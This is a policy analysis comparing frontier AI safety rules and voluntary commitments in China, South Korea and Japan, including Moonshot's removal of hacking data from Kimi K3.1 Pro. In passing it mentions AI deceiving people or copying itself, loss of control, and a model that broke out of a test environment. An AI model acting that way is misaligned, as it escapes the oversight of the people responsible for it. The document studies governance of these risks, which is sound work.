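Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen describes it as a standard regulators can use to assess them. This informal pressure is stronger in China than in Japan because of China's binding rules.

China's most important rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development if the company does not offer the results to the public. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general-purpose chatbot could.

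In 2024 TC260 published detailed requirements for the assessment, which a national standard has since replaced. The 2024 text listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group covered content that violates "core socialist values", and others covered discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions. People then checked the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of another set of questions, which it was not supposed to answer.

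So China already has a numerical standard that a service should meet before it opens to the public, while South Korea and Japan do not. In this respect, its system is stricter than the EU Code, under which developers choose their own thresholds and the Commission usually intervenes later.

But the Chinese standard measures average behaviour. A model can pass if it refuses 95 of every 100 forbidden questions, even if one of the five it answers is about making a nerve agent. That answer counts as one failure, the same as an answer to a forbidden political question. An average is a sensible measure for content that does limited harm each time it appears, but not for an ability that can do great harm if someone uses it once.

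The 2024 text advised providers to pay attention to AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to the use of AI to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The research exemption leaves another gap, because a Chinese developer whose model broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, would not yet be offering a service to the public. It is also not obvious that publishing a model's weights for download counts as a service.

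The Cybersecurity Law covers much more than public chatbots, but its revised text adds little on AI. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article creates no new legal requirements. Its duties fall on the government, as they mostly do in Japan's AI Promotion Act.

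China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents are more demanding. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, and within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. An AI-driven attack could require such a report, usually from the organisation whose network was attacked. A developer that discovers during testing that its model can carry out such an attack would not have to report it under these rules, because no incident would have occurred. Concordia AI notes that a standards body has also published guidelines for emergencies involving AI, but that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

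In July 2026, Chinese authorities began work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Most Chinese standards are recommendations, but companies have to follow the mandatory ones, so this could turn part of the framework into law. Of the planned rules, it is the most likely to cover a severe frontier risk, because excessive permissions and hijacked goals, which TC260 lists among the weaknesses of agents, could also lead an agent to attack a real network. The standard is less likely to cover help with biological weapons, which a model can provide in an ordinary conversation without acting as an agent.

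A general AI Law is much further away. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Experts wrote the draft laws that Concordia AI's newsletter covered in October 2026. Such drafts can influence what parliament eventually passes, but they are not binding. Later that month, Concordia AI also reported new Chinese export controls on AI, which it did not expect to end the release of open-weight models.

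Of these rules, none now in force requires a developer to test a new model before release for loss of control, autonomous hacking or help with weapons. The regulator may ask for such tests during the assessment of a service offered to the public, but the published requirements cover other things.

### Future duties or control of content

Sheehan and Singer describe a good precedent for reading the framework as a preview of future law. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by September 2025. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

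This work also seems set to cover frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found explicit references to them in China's national plans for AI standards. The new work on agents followed a year in which agents became much more capable, so standards bodies are at least responding to changes in the technology.

The opposing view is that severe risks appear in the guidance, but the purpose of the law is still to control content. The same precedent partly supports this view, because the labelling rules became binding first, and they help the state trace and control information as well as protect people from deception. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese experts and companies are still mainly concerned with practical matters such as model filing, content compliance and American chip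 restrictions. Many of them think China's existing rules are already fairly comprehensive.

Some official advisers also rank extreme risks low. CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, has proposed ranking AI risks by factors such as the severity and likelihood of harm. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT helps write national standards and evaluate models, so its ranking could influence which duties come first. In version 3.0, TC260 calls AI development the "first priority", although it wants safety to have equal weight.

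China's diplomatic statements have also been mixed. During a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". These positions are compatible, since a government can refuse to slow down and still require safety tests. But the template's rule against proceeding sometimes requires slowing down, and the Chinese government has given no sign that it would welcome such a rule.

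The framework may also partly take the place of regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that CAC, which has not hurried to issue new binding rules, keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. An update is quick to write and easy to correct, and companies that need CAC's goodwill may follow it even though it isn't binding. If voluntary compliance satisfies CAC, it has less reason to turn the guidance into law.

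The framework is probably a good guide to future duties where a danger resembles one Chinese regulators already manage. Cyberattacks and badly controlled agents fit easily into existing cybersecurity standards, and the mandatory agent standard is already in preparation. Dangers that arise during training or testing fit much less well, because the main binding rules begin when a service reaches the public. The agent standard will be an early test. If it requires developers to evaluate a model before release and hold it back when it fails, China will have moved much closer to the template. If it covers only permissions, records and emergency switches, it will make agents safer without changing who decides whether a dangerous model should exist.

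### Where China stands on the seven elements

In this table, "recommended" refers to the framework and the official accounts of it, and "required" refers to the binding rules. Several elements are both recommended and required, but for different risks.

| Element | Status in China | What the framework recommends | What the binding rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Recommended in part | Grades based on setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, for AI of every kind | Duties for public services that could influence opinion, whatever the model's abilities |
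| Written safety framework | Recommended in part | Internal safety management and emergency procedures, without a developer's own plan for each level of risk | A security assessment of the service, mainly on content |
| Evaluation for severe risks | Recommended | Company assessments, third-party verification and official spot checks | Tests of content, with no set test for weapons, loss of control or autonomous hacking |
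| Risk thresholds set in advance | Recommended in part | Official risk grades in place of thresholds that a developer sets for its model's abilities | Pass rates for content only |
| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | Recommended in part | Safeguards matched to the grade; no promise to withhold a model in the official accounts | Assessment and filing for public services, but no rule on severe risks |
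| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | Required in part | Sharing of incident notices and case studies | Filing with the regulator, mainly about the service and its content |
| Serious-incident reporting | Required in part | Emergency procedures, with little on frontier risks | Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but not of dangerous abilities found in testing |

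## Do Asian developers follow the template without a law?

Asian developers follow parts of the template voluntarily, but few have published anything as complete as the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul AI summit. The clearest exception is Naver, a South Korean internet company. Chinese developers have made broadly similar promises through an industry alliance, but outsiders can rarely see how they keep them.

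### Who signed the Seoul commitments

Three of the sixteen companies on the UK government's original list came from South Korea or China: Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai. None came from Japan. When the list grew in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies, including MiniMax. 01.AI also joined. By September 2025 the list had 20 signatories, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety in industry by CAICT, the Chinese government research academy.

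The original signatories had until February 2025 to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, and Naver's is the only one from South Korea, Japan or China. Samsung, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear in it, but neither do IBM and Mistral, so Asian companies were not the only ones to fall behind.

Zhipu may also doubt the template's central rule. Its founder, Tang Jie, argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A company with that view can still test its models carefully, but Zhipu releases open-weight models, and the Seoul commitments would sometimes require it to withhold one.

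### Naver's framework

Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, a month after the summit. The company named two severe risks: loss of control, and misuse such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

For loss of control, Naver promised to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, and to re-evaluate any system whose abilities had increased sixfold. For misuse, it uses a matrix based on whether a system serves a special purpose and how much it needs safeguards. Depending on the result, Naver releases the system and monitors it, limits access to authorised users, or adds safeguards before releasing it. Staff who find a problem pass it to a risk management group, which decides what to take to the board.

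The promise to hold a system back goes further than South Korean law. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act six months later, and Article 32 has no such rule. At least in this case, a Korean company adopted the template before legislators did, including a part they left out.

Naver's thresholds are weaker. A sixfold increase in ability only triggers another evaluation, and "six times as capable" is hard to define. General ability is also a poor measure of danger, since a model could acquire one dangerous ability while improving only modestly overall. The regular evaluation might catch this, but the framework does not specify in advance which results would be unacceptable.

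### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) released AI safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed at first, and by January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety.

The Shanghai version followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. It is called a "commitments framework" but is a list of seven promises, and each company has to work out its own procedures for keeping them.

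A company that accepts the Shanghai text promises to appoint someone to lead its safety work, manage risk throughout a model's life, and run red-team (adversarial) tests before it releases or updates a model. It also promises to protect its data and infrastructure, and to tell the public about its safety measures and its models' abilities and limits. These promises cover much of what the Seoul signatories accepted.

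The closest thing to a threshold is a promise to set "realistic" risk baselines, which each company defines for itself. A developer could satisfy the promise by deciding that its model may give harmful answers to no more than one test question in a thousand, without addressing weapons or loss of control. Companies also do not promise to withhold a model that misses its baseline.

On frontier risks, the Shanghai text adds promises to study AI misuse in frontier fields, prevent misuse in high-risk situations and cooperate internationally. But it names no specific weapon or type of attack, and it does not mention models that escape human control. Its testing promise prioritizes general reasoning and fields such as medicine, finance and law. A company could therefore test a large model thoroughly on legal advice and barely examine its hacking ability.

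CAICT seems to want more than this. In its 2026 report, it advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and it uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example. For more ordinary limits, its example is Alibaba, which has set requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The choice of an American framework to explain frontier risk limits to Chinese companies is telling, though CAICT may simply have picked a famous document.

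### What the signatories disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments, including their safety teams, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency procedures. Most signatories took part, a better response than many voluntary schemes get.

Companies published an average of about 2.4 examples each, across six areas of commitment. Even a company that published more would have been describing its general practices, as in the Hiroshima reports, and not how a particular model performed.

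Nobody yet checks these accounts systematically. CAICT suggests that sandbox tests and outside partners could help confirm them. It also reports that Chinese companies have no common process for finding, reporting and fixing risks, so the commitments have not yet produced anything like the template's incident reports.

The organisation behind the Shanghai text, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is unlikely to fill the gap by itself. It is a network of existing institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test frontier models itself. Some of its members did test them, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory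 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They checked for risks ranging from content that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The paper added that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

### A Chinese framework with real thresholds

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Chinese document closest to the template, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025, the same month as the Shanghai commitments. It takes a developer through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, comparing them with the thresholds, mitigating them and governing the whole process.

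It sets two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, the developer strengthens its safeguards and limits how it is deployed. Above the red line, the developer suspends development, deployment or both, which matches the template's rule against proceeding.

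The laboratory then applied the method to a range of Chinese and Western models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it.

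Those results are more than a year old, and the cyber finding in particular is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The work does show that Chinese researchers can write and use this kind of framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models, so the framework is more than advice to others. But it does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models reach far more people.

| Element | Naver's framework (2024) | Shanghai commitments (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) |
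|---|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Naver's most capable systems | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones | General-purpose models |
| Written safety framework | Yes, public | A risk management process, but no promise to publish a full framework | Yes, as a model for developers |
| Evaluation for severe risks | Every three months, for loss of control and misuse | Red-team tests before release, with frontier misuse in general terms | Yes, with seven areas in the first round of tests |
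| Risk thresholds set in advance | In part; a sixfold rise in ability triggers another evaluation | In part; each company sets its own "baselines" | Yes, yellow and red lines |
| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | In part; the misuse matrix can require Naver to hold a system back | Responses to risk, without a promise to withhold a model | Yes, including suspension above a red line |
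| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | The framework itself | Safety measures, abilities and limits | Published test results |
| Serious-incident reporting | Monitoring after release | Emergency response for infrastructure, without outside reports | Emergency control, as part of governance |

### How outsiders score the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades Asian and Western developers on the same scale. For the July edition, an independent panel of experts assessed nine companies in six areas. Three of the companies are Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The panel used American school grades, in which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

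No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) puts Meta fourth and xAI seventh. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did not fail, so they must have come fifth and sixth.

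The three top-ranked companies are all American, but below them nationality is a poor guide to rank. Two Chinese companies without a strong record of disclosure finished ahead of xAI, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU Code. Mistral had also signed both and still failed, so in the West too, companies' signatures are evidently a poor guide to what they do.

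Companies score higher on the index when they publish more, so it can underrate a careful company that discloses little. In the index's previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the widest gaps between the top three companies and the rest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and attributed these gaps to limited disclosure. The grades also combine governance and transparency with technical work, so they do not measure how safely a particular model behaves. The index includes no South Korean or Japanese companies, so Naver's promises have no independent score.

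The American research firm SemiAnalysis did a narrower count, covering only test results. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

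The percentage exaggerates the problem somewhat. Many of the 857 models must be small or old models, or minor variants, that no frontier framework would cover. A fairer count would include only each company's most capable releases. The news report also gives no equivalent figure for American developers. The timing is harder to excuse, because in 22 of the 31 cases the results came out after the model did, too late for customers or regulators to use them to question the release.

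Meanwhile, Western developers have been moving away from the template. The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Axios quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". A Chinese company that copied American practice in 2026 would therefore adopt weaker commitments than one that copied it in 2024. The gap between Chinese and American developers could close without any Chinese developer becoming more cautious.

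### Why Moonshot removed hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, was not among the original Seoul signatories, but in October 2026 it took one of the most concrete safety measures of any Chinese company. While developing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks. It kept the material that taught general coding.

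Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by testing the released model and a similar unfiltered version on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, gives scores of 90.5 percent for the unfiltered version and 81.0 percent for the released one. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

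Even so, K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the model it replaced, which scored 33 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, which is one likely reason the filtering had a small effect. Filtering the new material would not erase what K3 had already learned, and a model that gets better at programming in general will usually get better at hacking.

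The measure probably hurt Moonshot less than the hacking scores suggest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary programmers would hardly notice a difference. Customers who wanted the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems would lose more, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find such weaknesses.

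Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what other developers have released. If an American company releases a closed model that is better at hacking, Moonshot's limit rises too, even though Moonshot, unlike the American company, cannot block misuse or ban users. Under the template, a developer sets its risk threshold by deciding how much danger is too much, and competitors' releases do not change that threshold.

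The company also did not publish a score at which it would have withheld the weights. It reduced a risk and then released the model, without a rule for deciding when mitigation had failed. However, it reduced the risk before making the weights public, which is the right time to act for an open model.

No law in force explains the decision. A week before the release, the government proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The controls were only a draft, and Moonshot had already trained the model by then, though it might have known they were coming. TC260 had also warned of AI-driven cyberattacks a month earlier, in Framework 3.0. The Reuters report attributes the decision to Moonshot's own aim and mentions no safety framework, Chinese or foreign.

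Foreign testing may also have influenced Moonshot. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the leading American models but better than any other open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Three months later Moonshot released a successor trained on less hacking material, with what Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls a "frank account" of the change. Moonshot may have been responding to criticism, but the order of events does not prove it.

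Moonshot's release schedule made the foreign test more useful. The company offered K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It again left about twelve days between the two steps with K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can use this gap to test a model while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code requires this delay, but for open models it may be more useful than a published framework that nobody checks.

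### Whether companies are spreading the template

Naver is the best Asian example of the process Hodes describes, in which developers adopt shared practices before governments adopt shared laws. But it is only one company, and METR's comparison does not include Samsung, which signed the same text on the same day.

In China, the state is involved in the industry commitments that companies sign, because CAICT, which drafted both sets, answers to the industry ministry. A company that signs may be adopting an international norm, trying to please the ministry, or both. State involvement could make the commitments more effective, but it also lets the government change them when its priorities change.

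Moonshot's case suggests that the template's concerns and practices can spread without its written rules. The company shared the concern about dangerous cyber abilities and measured them before release, but it apparently did not adopt the rules. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. If so, more companies may take individual measures like these. Such measures can make a model safer, but they don't let the public predict how the company will handle its next one.

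The lack of disclosure makes it hard to tell how common such measures already are. Developers may have privately run thorough tests on some of the 813 models that have no safety disclosure, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. A Chinese company might have given its results to a regulator, or abandoned a dangerous model without telling anyone. Or it might have run no severe-risk tests at all.

Even Moonshot's disclosure, which shows how much the filtering reduced one ability, does not show what the company would have done if the filtered model had also scored 90 percent. A framework with thresholds would set that response before the test. Without one, people can learn how a developer would respond only when it gets an alarming result that a safeguard fails to improve, shortly before a planned release.

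## How much of the shared content is binding? Surveys of national rules

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, and only 85 of them (22 percent) are legally binding. Eight of South Korea's 16 provisions are binding, compared with none of Japan's 25.

### What the survey counted

The sample includes South Korea, Japan, the EU, Singapore, India and Taiwan. It leaves out China and the United States, which have frontier developers.

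The researchers searched official texts published by 30 July 2026. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, ways of testing models or checking claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and duties to report serious incidents. The paper calls these together an accountability chain, which runs from anticipating a harm to reporting it.

A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained a rule aimed at risks specific to such models. For each provision, the researchers recorded who has to act, how strong the wording is and whether the text is binding. They also recorded where they had searched for a rule and found none. Most policy trackers list only existing rules, so a country without a rule looks the same as one that nobody has checked.

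The survey's selection rules leave out some texts that matter in Asia. The survey lists no binding Japanese text, so the AI Promotion Act, which is a statute, must have fallen outside its scope. That is reasonable, because the Act covers AI in general and imposes few specific duties. The survey also excludes voluntary company commitments and non-binding international texts, so it omits the Hiroshima code. But it includes the EU Code, which makes Europe's guidance look more detailed than Japan's.

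### Wide coverage, little force

According to the paper's abstract, sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but the conclusion gives fifteen. Taiwan appears to explain the difference, because the coverage table lists an evaluation provision for it and the text says it has none.

Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas at least nominally, but only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Brazil and Japan have more than one provision in each. Japan's coverage is therefore among the most complete in the sample, although none of its provisions is binding.

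The EU has 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions have none. A jurisdiction may have many binding provisions that have little to do with frontier AI. The United Kingdom's twelve, for example, come from its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Few of the binding rules reach the company that builds the model:

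- **Risk assessment:** only the EU and South Korea have binding duties on providers that apply across the whole economy.
- **Evaluation:** the survey found 136 provisions. Six are binding, and at most two of those require a model's builder to test it.
- **Incident reporting:** the survey found 27 provisions. Three bind providers, and all three come from EU law.

Most provisions that call for safety testing name a test but set no benchmark or condition for failure. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a stated level of capability. Only the EU Code and one British text mention tests of "human uplift", which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Developers need such tests to learn whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

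The survey has no category for a developer's written safety framework or for a promise not to proceed. It compares four ways of restricting loss of control, and only the EU Code's version includes an instruction for developers to stop. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. An assessment framework from New South Wales, Australia, covers shutdown switches and limits on self-replication. An ethics text from the United Arab Emirates rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.

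### How the survey treats Article 32

Schwab and colleagues record five binding South Korean provisions on risk assessment. Article 32 is presumably among them because it requires operators to assess risks, but the paper never cites it by number and the individual records are not public.

The paper is less consistent about evaluation. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its chapter on evaluation says that Article 30 of the South Korean Act does. Article 30 comes just before the six articles that set rules for businesses, which is an unlikely place for a testing duty, so the abstract is probably more reliable.

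Article 32 itself does not require evaluation under the survey's definition, which covers only provisions that direct someone to measure or check something and identify what that is. Article 32 lets operators decide how to assess their risks. In practice, though, an operator could hardly assess whether its model can break into computer networks without testing it. The abstract is right about the wording of South Korean law, but it may understate what a covered operator would have to do.

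The survey found no incident-reporting channel in the Act or its decree. The only South Korean provision it counts is in the financial regulator's guidelines, under which financial companies should immediately report an AI incident that threatens to become a systemic risk. The guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty. The ministry's draft safety notice would fill much of this gap for the largest models.

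### Japan's purchasing rules

The firmest Japanese requirements in the survey come from a June 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. It sets testing and conformity requirements through check sheets. The buyer has to verify a system before release and again after a major model update. These rules apply only to companies that sell to the government, but a developer that wants those contracts has a commercial reason to comply.

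A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of the government's screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. The government issued the policy as guidance that named no supplier, but companies understood which one it meant.

The expert's rule has exceptions, since some businesses did not cooperate with the government's inquiries under the AI Promotion Act. It probably holds best for companies that depend on a ministry for contracts or licences.

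### Singapore, India and Taiwan

Singapore has more texts than Japan and South Korea combined, but they are mostly tools and advice. Its testing framework, AI Verify, is voluntary. It names specific technical attacks, which few government toolkits do, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold but does not define the threshold. The government's only firm commitment on frontier models is to test them itself.

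India has five provisions on incident reporting, as many as the EU. Two are guidelines from its computer emergency response team that set a six-hour deadline. Only one of the five is binding. It applies to online intermediaries such as social media platforms, which can lose their legal protection if they fail to act. Like Japan, India is relying on cooperation for its planned national incident database. It has chosen not to attach penalties to reports, in the hope of receiving more of them.

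Taiwan has two binding laws for particular sectors and a non-binding risk framework from July 2026. The framework asks government authorities to classify AI risks in fifteen areas, and it is one of the few texts outside the EU to cover weapons of mass destruction. Taiwan has no provision on reporting AI incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Texts | Provisions | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | Eight provisions in the AI Basic Act and its decree |
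| Japan | 5 | 25 | Nothing |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | Three texts, two of them for particular sectors |
| India | 9 | 20 | One provision, for online intermediaries |

### A Chinese-led study that includes China

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, covers 24 countries, including China. The Conference is an organisation based in Beijing. The study's three co-leads work at Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax, CAICT, the British Standards Institution, the safety organisation SaferAI and Hodes's AI Safety Connect. Everyone in the writing group came from Chinese institutions or the Conference itself. The study states that it does not represent any country's position.

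The researchers used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. A country in either of the top two tiers has "relatively stable arrangements" on that indicator.

Arrangements were strongest for institutions and organisation. About two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Just over 40 percent had them for independent verification, fewer than 40 percent for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses. Only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

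The study's written comparisons are between income groups, and it gives no overall country scores or rankings. South Korea, Japan and Singapore are in the high-income group, which was the best prepared. China, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam are in the upper-middle-income group, which was weaker on accountability and international cooperation. India, Egypt and Ethiopia make up the last group, whose weaknesses included technical evaluation. But the group averages combine South Korea with the United States, and China with Brazil and Mexico, so they provide little information about Asian policy.

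The criteria for the tiers also affect the results. A country can reach the second-highest tier for laws and policies with a rule on AI-generated content and one official investigation of an AI product. A promotion act that imposes no obligations also counts as legislation, so Japan's statute counts in its favor in this survey but not in the other. The test for deployment controls is much harder to meet, because an authority must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system. Part of the gap between laws and controls therefore comes from this difference in difficulty.

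The study's advice is closer to the template than its questions are. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and says the results could lead a developer to postpone a release. This advice goes further than TC260's Framework 3.0. But none of the study's 130 questions covers whether a country requires developers to set such thresholds, so the study cannot show how many countries follow the advice.

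### Scoring whole portfolios

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method. It covers the three main Asian cases, along with India, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The method scores a country's official texts as a whole, ties each judgement to a specific provision and records legal force separately. A detailed Japanese guideline can therefore score well for its content without being counted as law.

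Comparing countries by their portfolios, as Prabhakar and colleagues do, is fairer than choosing one prominent law from each. Their scores are still not comparable with the percentages in the other two surveys. Schwab and colleagues count provisions on general-purpose AI, and the World Internet Conference combines rules with records of official action. Prabhakar and colleagues assess what a portfolio provides on paper for AI as a whole, including public benefits and support for innovation, so a country could score well with very few rules for frontier models.

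### How far to trust the counts

The 22 percent figure is less precise than it looks, because the 382 provisions include those in bills that no parliament has passed, such as Kenya's and Chile's. Leaving the bills out would raise the binding share.

The count also gives every provision the same weight. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a text, so a duty to assess a frontier model throughout its life counts the same as a rule about synthetic campaign videos. If South Korea had divided Article 32 into three articles, its total would have risen without any change in its operators' duties. The researchers accept that their totals measure the density of rules rather than their strength.

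Anthropic's Claude Opus proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, or 80 percent, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. The team relied on AI translation for the Korean texts because it did not read Korean well enough. It checked the translations by back-translation and asked outside experts to review the results. This process could have produced the contradiction over Article 30, though the cause may just be careless drafting.

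The choice of categories favours the EU, because the researchers based them partly on the AI Act. They acknowledge this and also warn against generalising from their twenty jurisdictions, which they did not choose at random. These problems are unlikely to overturn the main result, since almost any method of counting would find far more guidance than binding duties on developers. They are still a good reason to ignore small differences between countries.

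### What this means for the three views

For countries without frontier developers, the surveys suggest that Asian and Western rules are similar in form but differ in legal force. Under the adoption view, legal duties should increasingly match, but in Asia only South Korea's come close to matching Western ones. The prohibitions give some support to the departure view, since 90 concern a use of AI and only 24 concern a capability. A government can test for a capability before release, but it can usually enforce a rule about use only after someone has broken it.

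Governments agree that someone should assess risks, test models and report accidents, but they have not agreed on which results would be unacceptable or what a developer must do after getting one.

Neither South Korea's nor Japan's law requires thresholds set in advance. The surveys suggest that such thresholds are rare everywhere outside the EU Code, so their absence does not show that Asian governments rejected them. Weak safety institutes are also common. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Japan's AISI and its South Korean counterpart are typical in lacking that power.

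China fits the third view less well because it has many binding rules but most of them concern content. If researchers coded Chinese law the way Schwab and colleagues coded the others, they would probably find a large share of binding provisions but very few about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

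## Is the resemblance copying?

The clearest case of borrowing in the three Asian regimes is South Korea's compute threshold for Article 32, which the science ministry set at 10^26 FLOP, taking an American standard into account. Most of the other similarities have better explanations than copying, mainly that Asian and Western governments helped write the same international texts and read the same reports of dangerous model behaviour. A government copying the template would probably have included its most distinctive parts, the risk thresholds set in advance and the rule against proceeding, but South Korean law and Japanese guidance contain neither.

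### What each explanation predicts

The resemblance has four plausible explanations. Asian governments may have borrowed directly from Western laws. Asian and Western governments may have drawn on common sources, or responded separately to the same dangers. Global companies may also have carried one set of practices into every market.

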